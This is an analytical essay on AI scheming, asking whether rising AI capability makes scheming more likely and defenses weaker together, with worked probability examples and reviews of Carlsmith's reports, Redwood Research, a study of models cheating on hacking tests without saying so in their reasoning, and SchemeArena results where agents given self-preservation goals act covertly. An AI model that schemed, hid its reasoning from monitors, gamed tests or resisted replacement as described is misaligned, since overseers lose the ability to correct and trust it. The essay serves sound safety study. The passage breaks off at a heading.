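# AI capability, scheming and the strength of defenses: whether the risks rise together

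## Scheming, defenses and chains of probabilities

Developers train today's most advanced AI systems by running a large neural network through enormous numbers of examples and tasks while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights toward whatever behavior scores better. Training shapes what the AI does where developers can check, but it gives them no direct way to choose the motives behind that behavior or to identify them afterwards. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do great harm and how to prevent it, worry in particular that an AI might behave well because good behavior is, for now, its best route to power. They call this scheming or, especially in older writing, deceptive alignment.

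For scheming to cause a disaster, the people and systems that guard against the scheming AI would also have to fail. One way to estimate the danger is to multiply the probability that an AI schemes by the probability that the defenses then fail. Both probabilities depend on the AI's capability, meaning how well it performs across demanding tasks. Treating capability as a single number is crude, since an AI may be excellent at programming and poor at something else, but it keeps the arithmetic manageable. More capability may make scheming more likely, and it makes any AI that does scheme more dangerous. It also gives the defenders better AIs to work with, and nobody has settled which of these two effects on defense is larger.

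### What counts as scheming

The standard long treatment of scheming is Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). It defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, much as an employee might seek good performance reviews for the money and status they bring. AIs may also scheme after deployment, so a slightly wider definition works better for thinking about defenses. In this wider sense, scheming means behaving well in training or under observation as part of a plan to gain power later.

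Schemers differ from other badly motivated AIs in how they respond to checks. In a February 2024 talk on the report, Carlsmith imagined an AI whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. If it has learned to want anything made of gold, the developers can put a gold star closer than the nearest coin and see which it goes for. If it wants the reward itself, they can leave the reward mechanism open to tampering, and it should tamper. A schemer would neither go for the star nor tamper, because it is trying to look like the AI its developers want and has some idea of how they check.

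To scheme, an AI needs situational awareness. It has to know that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the outside world works. Carlsmith expects this by default in advanced AIs that work on real tasks with live access to the internet, because the knowledge is useful for tasks such as answering someone's email.

A scheming AI also needs goals that reach beyond the training episode. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the AI to get results, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. An AI that ignored everything after the episode could score just as well, and training penalizes long-range goals whenever they reduce reward within the episode. But goals don't obviously come with time limits, and developers have commercial reasons to train AIs on long projects, such as making money for a company over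 a year.

Finally, scheming has to be a good strategy for those goals, which depends on two doubtful claims. One is that playing along protects the AI's goals from further change. Carlsmith compares the AI to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine rewires his brain a little every time he stacks better or worse than expected. By the end, he may well care about bricks. The other claim is that the surviving goals will end up with enough power to make the wait worthwhile. If a developer builds three models in succession and only the last will be able to escape, the first model gains little by playing along unless the last happens to share its goals or it can pass its goals down through the second.

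This last requirement ties scheming to the strength of the defenses. Carlsmith points out that a prison's security affects whether inmates bother to plan an escape. If an AI can see that takeover attempts will probably fail, and it wants other things as well, it has less reason to scheme. Someone who thinks human security will be fragile against advanced AI should expect this deterrent to be weak.

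### What stands in a schemer's way

Defenses are everything that could detect, contain, correct or outcompete a scheming AI, including human staff and other AIs.

Researchers have discussed detection most. Carlsmith's list of research directions includes traps, which are staged to look like real chances to escape or seize control, and "honest tests", in which developers openly offer the AI a better deal than scheming would bring (say, a secure but generous supply of computing power to use as it likes) and watch what it does with it. Interpretability researchers try to infer an AI's motives from its internal workings. Developers can also push an AI to reason in writing that people can follow, and leave that writing unscored in training so that the AI has less reason to tidy it up.

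Containment is meant to stop an AI from escaping or taking over, even if it is scheming and no one has detected it. It consists of computer security, limits on what the AI is allowed to access, and monitoring.

Correction and competition apply once an AI has begun to act. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an earlier and broader report, describes how companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and engineers might change their practices after a serious incident. His precedent is nuclear power, which shrank in countries such as the United States partly because of high-profile accidents. The AI also has to compete with many rivals for money, computing power and labor. Even if it outperforms any individual worker, it may lose to a large organization with the best available technology, which could include aligned AIs (AIs that want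 what their developers intend).

Defense failure is the event that the defenses in place would not stop a schemer as capable as AI is at that point. Defenses can therefore be too weak even in a world where no AI schemes, just as a levee can be too low in a year without a flood. This definition lets us ask whether weak defenses and scheming tend to occur in the same worlds.

### Multiplying the steps

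A chain estimate is a probability of catastrophe that someone reaches by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. For scheming, the shortest version has two:

P(scheming and defense failure) = P(scheming) × P(defense failure, given scheming)

The words "given scheming" mean that the second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of the step in worlds where the earlier step has already happened. It can differ from the marginal probability, the chance averaged over all worlds, and people easily use the marginal probability by mistake.

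The best-known longer chain comes from Carlsmith's 2021 report. It covers AI systems up to 2070 that beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what it would mean to hold power over people. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had come true.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
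|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
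| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimates had shifted, but he gave a new figure only for the total, now above 10%. He was originally uncertain about the numbers too. Using his low-end guesses at every step gave a product of roughly 1%, using his high-end guesses gave roughly 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

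One of his own warnings applies to scheming. People find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened, so they may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. The 40% for full disempowerment, for example, is conditional on AIs having already done a trillion dollars of damage, so estimating it properly means picturing a world where that has happened. The AIs in that world are probably more capable than one would otherwise have guessed, and the safeguards worse. Someone who instead asks how well humanity would cope with rogue AI in general will get a different number, quite possibly a lower one.

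The chain covers all power-seeking AI. Scheming is one way a dangerous system could look attractive to deploy, but in 2021 Carlsmith considered it a fairly specific behavior and was unsure how common it would be. He also considered developers who overestimate their control over a profitable system, and developers who know the risk but deploy anyway because competitors will. So neither the 5% nor the later figure above 10% is a probability of catastrophe from scheming, and one can't be derived from the six steps.

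### Two published probabilities of scheming

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming itself at about 25%, under several conditions. The AI has to be coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human. Its developers have to have trained it by the standard methods of the time, starting with self-supervised pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting pieces of a huge body of data. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its behavior supply the reward, over varied, long, real-world tasks. The plan to gain power also has to account for a substantial part of the AI's good performance. Carlsmith said that the number came from his gut and that he had built no quantitative model. In the 2024 talk he lowered it slightly, to "maybe 20%".

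Those conditions already include situational awareness, one of the three requirements for scheming, so the 25% reflects uncertainty about only the other two. A chain of probabilities that uses this figure therefore needs a separate probability that developers build an AI of this kind at all, but it shouldn't be discounted again for the chance that the AI fails to understand its situation.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AIs under control, also arrived at about 25%. His estimate, in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), is the probability that the first AIs capable of replacing top human experts are schemers. It isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's, which is for a given training method and a rough level of ability. Greenblatt's is for a capability milestone, so it has to average over the ways developers might reach it.

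The two estimates apply to different levels of capability, one to AI somewhat above human level and the other to AI good enough to replace top experts. Neither figure necessarily holds for a much weaker or much stronger AI. A forum post, *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?*, sorts models into five levels of capability, from those of 2025 to superhuman ones, and sets out to estimate the probability that scheming emerges at each.

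### If AI turns out more capable than expected

Suppose someone estimates the probabilities of scheming and of defense failure for a certain level of AI capability, then learns that AI will be much more capable than that. Which of the two estimates should change, and in which direction?

Scheming should probably become more likely as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith thinks the risk grows with more powerful models, which are better placed to escape and to cooperate with other AIs. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* lists a rising chance of egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives and works against its developers, as its first reason for expecting more danger. How strong the grounds are for expecting scheming to become more likely is a separate question.

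It is harder to say how the chance that defenses fail changes with capability, though at low capability it is fairly clear that it rises. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, separates the chance that an AI can scheme from the chance of an unacceptable outcome if it does scheme. One of its arguments for a low second number is that the AI may be too weak to do such harm even if no one tries to stop it. That argument stops holding as capability grows, because a stronger schemer hides better, breaks into more systems and can persuade more people, and its work becomes harder for humans to check.

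But developers who can build a stronger AI can also use strong AIs to monitor other AIs, find security holes before an attacker does, and work out how to train the next model safely. As Carlsmith says of hacking, an AI's skill matters relative to the defenses of its own time, and those could advance too. They might also lag. If making an AI trustworthy costs money or reduces its performance, cautious developers will defend with weaker systems than reckless ones release, and when progress is very fast, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The case for these defenses also assumes that the defending AIs are not schemers themselves.

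Some invented numbers show how the overall risk depends on whether greater AI capability helps schemers or defenders more. If the chance of scheming is 25% and the chance that defenses then fail is 40%, the overall risk is 10%. More capable AI might raise the chance of scheming to 40%. If it also helps schemers more than defenders, and the chance of failure rises to 60%, the overall risk more than doubles, to 24%. If it helps defenders more, and the chance of failure drops to 20%, the overall risk falls to 8%, even though scheming is more likely.

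## How capability can make two steps rise or fall together

For a known level of AI capability, the risk is the chance of scheming multiplied by the chance that defenses then fail. A forecast for 2035, for example, has to average over the possible levels, because nobody knows how capable AI will be by then. Multiplying the two chances at each level and then averaging the products usually gives a different answer from averaging each chance separately and then multiplying the averages.

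The answers differ because capability is a common cause, a factor that changes the probability of both steps. For example, a storm can raise a river and cut the power to the pumps that protect a town. Floods and pump failures then coincide more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, even though neither causes the other. Capability can make the two steps coincide either more or less often.

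### Covariance between two yes-or-no events

Let S equal 1 if an AI schemes and 0 if it doesn't, and let F equal 1 if the defenses would fail and 0 if they would hold. Averaged over all possible worlds, with each world weighted by its probability, S comes to P(S), the marginal probability of scheming. The average of S × F is the probability that both happen. The covariance is the difference between that probability and what it would be if the two events were unrelated:

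Cov(S, F) = P(S and F) − P(S) × P(F)

Dividing by P(S) and rearranging gives the probability that defenses fail given scheming:

P(F | S) = P(F) + Cov(S, F) / P(S)

If the covariance is positive, defenses are more likely to fail in worlds with scheming than in worlds without it. If it is negative, they are less likely to. (Correlation, strictly speaking, is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the two always have the same sign.)

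The marginal probabilities alone loosely constrain the probability that both events happen. If P(S) is 30% and P(F) is 35%, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0, if defenses fail only in worlds without scheming, to 30%, if they fail in every world with it. The product, 10.5%, is one value in that range.

Decision analysts conventionally handle this problem by building up the probabilities of all combinations of events from marginal and conditional probabilities (Clemen and Reilly 1999), but the number of judgments required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A full description of six yes-or-no steps takes 63 numbers. Carlsmith's six-step chain needs six because it follows only the branch on which every step happens. To reduce the work, analysts look for conditional independence, where two variables stop being related once a third is fixed. Capability is an obvious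 candidate for the third variable here.

### Splitting the covariance by capability

Call capability C. The scheming curve, P(S | C), is the probability of scheming at each level of capability, and the failure curve, P(F | C), is the probability of defense failure at each level. At any one level, the definition of covariance gives

P(S and F | C) = P(S | C) × P(F | C) + Cov(S, F | C)

Now average both sides over the levels, weighting each by its probability and writing E for the average:

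P(S and F) = E[P(S | C) × P(F | C)] + E[Cov(S, F | C)]

Finally, subtract P(S) × P(F) from both sides. The left side becomes the covariance of S and F. On the right, P(S) is the average of the scheming curve and P(F) is the average of the failure curve, so the average product of the curves minus the product of their averages is the covariance between the curves themselves:

Cov(S, F) = Cov(P(S | C), P(F | C)) + E[Cov(S, F | C)]

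Statisticians call this the law of total covariance. The covariance between the curves is positive if scheming tends to be likely at the capability levels where defenses are weak. It can be large even if scheming and defense failure are independent at every level. The average of the covariances within levels measures the dependence that remains once capability is fixed, which could arise, for instance, because the AIs that monitor a schemer may be schemers too.

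The between-levels part is the covariance between the scheming curve and the defense-failure curve. For any two possible worlds, we can multiply the difference in their probabilities of scheming by the difference in their probabilities of defense failure, taken in the same order. The covariance is half the average of this product over random pairs of worlds. If both curves rise with capability, the more capable world in a pair has the higher value on both, so the product is positive. If one curve rises and the other falls, the product is negative. If the failure curve rises and then falls, some pairs give positive products and others negative ones, and the covariance depends on which pairs are likely.

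### An example with two levels

Suppose low and high capability are equally likely, and scheming becomes more likely as capability rises. As AI gets more capable, the defenses could either fall behind or pull ahead.

| | Low capability | High capability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of scheming | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of failure, if defenses fall behind | 10% | 60% | 35% |
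| Probability of failure, if defenses pull ahead | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Assume for now that scheming and defense failure are independent at each capability level. If defenses fall behind, both happen in 1% of low-capability worlds and 30% of high-capability worlds, for an average of 15.5%. The product of the marginals is only 10.5% (30% × 35%), so the covariance is 0.155 − 0.105 = +0.05. If defenses pull ahead, both happen in 4% of low-capability worlds and 10% of high-capability worlds, for an average of 7%. The product of the marginals is 9%, so the covariance is 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.02.

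If defenses fall behind, P(F | S) is 0.155 / 0.3, or about 52%, compared with 28% without scheming. If defenses pull ahead, P(F | S) is 0.07 / 0.3, or about 23%, compared with 33% without scheming.

Scheming doesn't affect the defenses in this example. It is only evidence about whether capability is high. Before we learn whether there is scheming, the probability of high capability is 50%. If there is scheming, that probability rises to five-sixths, because scheming is five times as likely when capability is high as when it is low. P(F | S) is therefore a weighted average of the failure probabilities at high and low capability, with weights of five-sixths and one-sixth.

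Dependence within a level could reverse the result. In the case where defenses pull ahead, suppose that at high capability they fail 30% of the time if the AI schemes and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Half of the AIs at that level scheme, so the average failure rate is still 20% and neither curve changes. But the covariance at high capability is now 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. That level has a 50% chance, so this adds 0.025 to the total covariance, which goes from −0.02 to +0.005. A falling failure curve is therefore not quite enough to show that scheming coincides with strong defenses.

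### An example where the sign depends on the forecast

The probability that defenses fail may not rise or fall steadily with capability. Defenders might be safe at first because the AIs are too weak to do much harm, then exposed for a while, then safer again once defenders have learned to use strong AIs themselves. For example, the probability of scheming might be 5%, 30% and 60% at low, middle and high capability, while the probability of defense failure is 10%, 50% and 20%.

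If the levels are equally likely, the average probability of scheming is 31.7% and the average probability of failure is 26.7%. Their product is 8.4% and the probability of both is 9.2%, so the covariance is about +0.007. If another forecaster accepts the same curves but thinks AI will probably be more capable, and gives the levels probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%, the averages become 41% and 32.5%. Their product is then 13.3% and the probability of both is 12.2%, so the covariance is about −0.011.

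Comparing capability levels in pairs shows why the sign changes. For each pair, we multiply the difference in scheming by the difference in failure and by the probabilities of the two levels.

| Levels compared | Product of the differences | Contribution, levels equally likely | Contribution, weights of 10%, 45%, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Middle and high | 0.30 × −0.30 = −0.090 | −0.010 | −0.018 |
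| Low and high | 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.007 | −0.011 |

The forecaster who expects more capable AI assigns most of the probability to capability levels where defenses are improving. So two people can agree about how scheming and defenses respond to capability and still disagree about whether the correlation between them is positive or negative, because the sign also depends on how capable they expect AI to be.

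The sign of the correlation also doesn't show how large the risk is. The forecaster with the negative correlation has the higher probability that an AI schemes and defenses fail, 12.2% compared with 9.2% for the other forecaster, because they think scheming and weak defenses are each more likely.

### Worlds, dates and systems

So far, we have treated capability as varying across possible worlds at one date, because we don't know how capable AI will be in 2035. It can also vary across dates in one world, as AI improves, or across AI systems at one date, since developers run both small and large models. The formula applies in all three cases, but C means something different in each, and the sign of the covariance can differ.

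Suppose AI progress could be slow or fast, and either way a developer runs a small model and a large one. For each model, these invented numbers are the probability that it schemes and the probability that the defenses would fail against a schemer of its ability.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | schemes 5%, defenses fail 20% | schemes 20%, defenses fail 60% |
| Fast progress | schemes 20%, defenses fail 5% | schemes 50%, defenses fail 30% |

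In both the slow-progress and fast-progress worlds, the large model is more likely than the small one to scheme, and defenses are more likely to fail against it. Within each world, the same staff and monitoring software guard both models, and the stronger model is harder to stop. Scheming and defense failure are therefore positively correlated across systems. For the large model, they are negatively correlated across worlds. It is more likely to scheme in the fast-progress world, but defenses are less likely to fail because fast progress has also given defenders much better tools.

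Neither correlation has a fixed sign. A developer that guards its strongest model far more heavily than its small ones could make the correlation across systems negative. If fast progress leaves defenders no time to use their better tools, the correlation across worlds could be positive.

Researchers who test a small and a large model in the same month against the same monitor learn how scheming and evasion vary across systems. They may find that the larger model both schemes more and evades the monitor more often. A forecaster can't infer from this whether worlds with more capable AI in 2035 will have weaker defenses, because the defenders in those worlds would have different monitors.

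When the correlation is taken across dates, the weights are the shares of time that a world spends at each capability level. With the same three-level curves, the correlation is positive if the world spends equal time at each level, but negative if it spends one year at low capability and four and a half years at each of the others. How long the exposed middle period lasts depends on the speed of progress and how quickly defenders respond.

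A correlation across dates also poorly summarizes the danger over a whole period. Defenses may be strong in most of the years when AIs scheme, but if a scheming AI gets past weak defenses in one of the other years, there may be no later chance to use strong ones.

### When the correlation changes an estimate

A chain estimate that uses the right conditional probabilities already includes the correlation. In the two-level example, 30% × 51.7% gives 15.5% if defenses fall behind, and 30% × 23.3% gives 7% if they pull ahead. Both are correct, and adjusting them for the correlation would count it twice.

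The error comes from multiplying marginal probabilities, which gives 10.5% if defenses fall behind (about a third too low) and 9% if they pull ahead (nearly 30% too high). People tend to make this error when the numbers come from different sources. For example, someone might take Carlsmith's 25% for scheming, which applies to AI somewhat better than humans, and multiply it by a general impression of how good defenses will be. That impression averages over worlds where AI is much weaker or much stronger.

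The probability of a step can depend on which steps come before it. In a shorter version of his chain, Carlsmith dropped the step about strong incentives to build powerful AI and gave the step about alignment being difficult 35% instead of 40%, because dangerous systems would be less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives.

Dropping the conditions can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six steps as unconditional claims, as he notes in a footnote. This doesn't affect his argument, which disputes the case for expecting AI to seek power on a catastrophic scale. But a reader who put probabilities on the restated claims and multiplied them would count the earlier steps more than once. For example, one claim is that some of the misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact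 ways, which can only happen if people have built and deployed such systems. Its unconditional probability therefore already includes the earlier steps. On Carlsmith's numbers it would be about 14%, and multiplying it by the 21% for the earlier steps would wrongly reduce it to about 3%.

If defense failure is defined for worlds both with and without a schemer, its marginal probability doesn't include the probability of scheming, which avoids that kind of double counting. That marginal probability can still be the wrong number to multiply by.

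A correctly written chain of conditional probabilities can still give a wrong answer if the numbers put into it are marginal probabilities. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticizes a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on these grounds. In the model, humanity survives if scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI, if people ban such AI, if the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Each safeguard matters only if the ones before it have failed. With a 50% chance of failure at every step, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%.

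Grossi objects that the best way to oversee powerful AI will probably involve AI, which won't work if alignment has already failed. If methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't are equally likely to be what makes oversight work, a failure of alignment halves the chance that oversight succeeds. The chance that oversight fails then rises from 50% to 75%, and putting that number into the same formula raises the probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) Grossi assumes the even split for lack of information and grants that this way of assigning probabilities is controversial, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

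With many steps, wrongly assuming independence can make the risk look far too small. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all of them to fail at once. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, it happens 10% of the time, because the last nine safeguards add nothing. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would then be better than all ten.

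The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, but even a modest common cause can make the independent estimate far too low. Suppose each safeguard fails 40% of the time in the fifth of worlds with the most capable AI and 2.5% of the time in the rest, so that it still fails 10% of the time on average. Even if the failures are independent within each group of worlds, all ten safeguards fail together in about 2 worlds in 100,000, which is about 200,000 times the independent estimate. Capability could well be such a common cause. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in capability as a shared weakness, since some techniques may keep AI safe only up to a certain level of capability.

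The other common mistake is to update the probability of only one step after learning something about capability. Suppose a forecaster in the two-level example learns which level AI will reach. The probability of scheming then changes from 30% to either 50% or 10%, and the probability of failure has to change too.

| Case and news | Risk before the news | Changing scheming only | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
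| Defenses fall behind; capability is high | 15.5% | 25.8% | 30% |
| Defenses fall behind; capability is low | 15.5% | 5.2% | 1% |
| Defenses pull ahead; capability is high | 7% | 11.7% | 10% |
| Defenses pull ahead; capability is low | 7% | 2.3% | 4% |

The relative error is largest when defenses fall behind and the forecaster learns that capability is low. If they then update only the probability of scheming, their estimate is five times the true risk. Learning that capability is high causes a smaller error because P(F | S) already mostly reflected high-capability worlds.

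For the same reason, it is possible to adjust too much. If defenses fall behind, learning that capability is high raises the marginal probability of failure by 25 points, from 35% to 60%. Adding 25 points to the conditional probability as well would raise it from 52% to 77%, but it should also be 60%. Once capability is known, the marginal and conditional probabilities of failure are the same in this example, because the two steps are independent within each capability level.

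People who catch an AI scheming will usually have a good idea of how capable it is. The between-levels part of the covariance is then close to zero, so the discovery changes the odds of defense failure only if scheming and defense failure are connected at that level of capability.

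## Whether more capable AIs are more likely to scheme

Carlsmith and Redwood Research give reasons to expect that more capable AIs will be more likely to scheme. These reasons have as much to do with how developers are likely to make AIs more capable as with capability itself, so the relationship could be different if AIs were built differently. A few experiments have compared weaker models with stronger ones, and their results conflict on which behave worse.

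### Why the curve might rise

More capability could help an AI meet all the requirements for scheming, including situational awareness and long-range goals. It could also make scheming harder for developers to notice and train away.

How easily developers notice scheming depends partly on where the AI does its thinking. Leading models work through hard problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, which developers can read. Models also do some reasoning inside the network, between one written word and the next, where nobody can reliably follow it. Redwood Research expects this opaque reasoning to get stronger as models improve. Developers may read a scheme that an AI has to work out in writing, and change the training in response. If the AI can plan silently, training will reward its good behavior without changing the motive behind it.

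More capable models don't necessarily reason more opaquely, though. A model that improves mainly by writing longer chains of thought may be barely better than its predecessor at reasoning without writing out its steps. Redwood Research acknowledges that the relationship between capability and opacity in future systems isn't obvious, but it expects developers to move toward designs in which a model passes itself strings of numbers, sometimes called neuralese, instead of words. A developer could refuse to build such a model, though its models would presumably perform worse.

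Models' written reasoning is already an incomplete record. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers cases where models broke the rules of its hacking tests. It reports that models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, while others considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. This is weak evidence of hidden planning, because looking up an answer on the internet takes no elaborate plan. A model would find it much harder to work out a months-long scheme to win power without writing anything down.

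Redwood Research also expects more of the gains in capability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward depends on how a project turns out after many steps. Such tasks require an AI to plan ahead, hold on to resources and get around obstacles, which are habits a schemer could use. But an AI could plan a three-week project brilliantly without caring about anything that happens after it ends. Even then, an AI that wants something bad can do more harm within a single project as projects get longer.

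Situational awareness almost certainly increases with capability, but it can raise the likelihood of scheming only up to a point. Once every advanced model knows that it is in training, further gains may make a model better at scheming, but they no longer remove a barrier to it. Awareness therefore helps explain why a model from 2030 might scheme when one from 2020 could not, but it gives much less reason to think that an AI far above human level is more likely to scheme than one slightly above it.

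To scheme, an AI also needs coherent goals. If its goals change from one conversation to the next, it gains nothing by behaving well today for the sake of an opportunity next year. Training AIs to pursue an objective for weeks might give them more stable goals of their own. Researchers can partly test whether greater capability makes an AI's goals more stable.

Redwood Research also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, well before the overall risk gets that high. It estimates that the overall risk at that point would still be less than 3% as bad as an AI takeover, even if developers made no special effort against it. An AI might start scheming once it can reason silently about its situation, but to take over it would have to beat everyone trying to stop it, and would probably need much wider access than current AIs get. If this is right, AIs in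 some range of capability may scheme but still be too weak to achieve much by it.

If models keep reasoning in legible writing, however, Redwood Research thinks egregious misalignment might become plausible only once AIs are already very capable and have extensive access. The likelihood of scheming could therefore start to rise early or late, depending on whether developers keep that reasoning legible, which they haven't settled. A forecaster who doesn't know what they will choose has to average over both cases.

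### Whether failures become more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether more capable models fail in a more consistent way. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times. If it picks the same wrong answer every time, its error comes from bias, a steady pull in one direction. If its answers are scattered, the error comes from variance. Total error is the sum of the two:

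error = bias² + variance

The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if they are all random. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence, whereas the failures of a highly incoherent AI would be more like industrial accidents.

The researchers measured this on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the more random its mistakes were. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

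On easy questions, mistakes were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, mistakes became more random with size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it over many steps.

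Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would weaken the case that scheming becomes more likely with capability, since scheming needs consistency over long periods. But random error doesn't necessarily grow, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and total error is shrinking. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, half of it variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, 70% of it variance. The consistent part drops from 20 to 3, and the random part from 20 to 7.

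The experiment also measures consistency only in wrong answers, and a schemer would mostly give right ones to hide its aims. A model could pass every programming test for the sake of a long-term plan, and the method would find no errors to analyze. The researchers also note that their tasks had clear correct answers, so the training target and the intended target were about the same. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as capability grows, because the model would get better at hitting the wrong target.

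Judging by models from around 2025, greater capability doesn't automatically make an AI's goals more coherent. Developers may still make them more coherent on purpose, because they want agents that can finish long jobs. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in the study, as expected statistically, but an agent acting in the real world often can't undo its actions and try again.

### Why the curve might stay flat or fall

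More capable AIs are better at understanding what people mean. A weak model trained to reduce customer complaints might delete the complaint form, while a stronger one would infer that the company wanted happier customers. If misaligned goals mostly come from such misunderstandings, they should become rarer as models improve, and AIs would have less reason to scheme.

This argument works better for honest mistakes than for scheming, because a schemer already understands its instructions and follows them for its own reasons. Better understanding can help only if it comes early enough in training to shape what the AI wants. If an AI understands what its developers intend before it has stable goals of its own, training may be able to make it pursue that intention directly. Once it has such goals, the same understanding makes it better at pretending to share its developers' aims.

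Another reason for optimism is that each generation of AI can help train the next. A well-behaved model can read its successor's reasoning, grade its behavior and design tests that people wouldn't think of. The successor is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, which gives the overseer time to instill good values before the successor overtakes it. If this works every time, the risk of scheming could stay flat however capable AIs become, since no generation has to be aligned from scratch.

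Suppose each handover from one AI generation to the next has a 2% chance of going wrong in a way that later generations inherit. After twenty handovers, the chance that at least one has gone wrong is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), so the risk would rise slowly across generations even though each handover was 98% reliable. People can lower this risk by checking each new model themselves and repairing the problems they find, but this gets harder as the models surpass human abilities.

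The chance of a bad handover may not stay at 2% either. If the capability gap between successive models grows, overseeing the next one gets harder each time. Whether the gap grows depends on how we measure it. If the length of task that an AI can finish doubles with each generation, the gap grows in hours but stays the same in doublings. Nobody knows which measure is the better guide to the difficulty of oversight.

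Both arguments for a flat curve depend on developers getting better at training AIs over time. This improvement could lower the curve from one year to the next, while the more capable models in any one year are still more likely to scheme than the less capable ones.

### Scheming rates in models of different sizes

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 simulated workplace scenarios to study what makes AI agents scheme. In each, the agent has software tools, files and an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. To vary the circumstances, the researchers may give the agent a long-term goal such as protecting itself from replacement, threaten it with consequences if it fails, hint at how to pursue the goal, or tell it that someone is monitoring it. In one example, the agent audits a bank's security and has the long-term goal of making the bank dependent on it.

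Another AI model reads the transcript and labels it as scheming if the agent pursued a misaligned goal and acted covertly. This definition is looser than Carlsmith's, which also requires that the agent behave well as a way to gain power later.

With no goal, threat or hint, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases. Threats alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. Giving the agent an explicit long-term goal had by far the largest effect.

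| Model | Long-term goal only | With a light hint as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.1% | 98.9% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 63.1% |

The two Qwen3 models make the cleanest comparison because they come from the same family and differ mainly in size (8 billion and 32 billion adjustable weights). The larger one schemed slightly less, but with 400 scenarios each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference could be chance. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so their similar rates are little evidence about much more capable models. With the hint, both rates are so close to 100% that the test couldn't have detected an increase.

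The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a first round, which included a goal and a hint. Those four models included Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B. If anything, this should have raised the larger model's rate relative to the smaller model's, but it still wasn't higher.

The labeling is a more serious problem. The researchers checked the AI judge against human readers and reported 100% recall (it caught every transcript that the humans considered scheming), 83.03% precision and 83.03% accuracy. All three figures can be correct only if the judge labeled every transcript in the check as scheming, including the 17% that the humans had cleared. The judge clearly doesn't do this everywhere, or the rates without a goal would be 100% too. But the check provides no evidence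 that it can recognize an innocent transcript, and the baseline of 22% to 32% depends on that ability.

### Newer models, bad behavior and the capacity for harm

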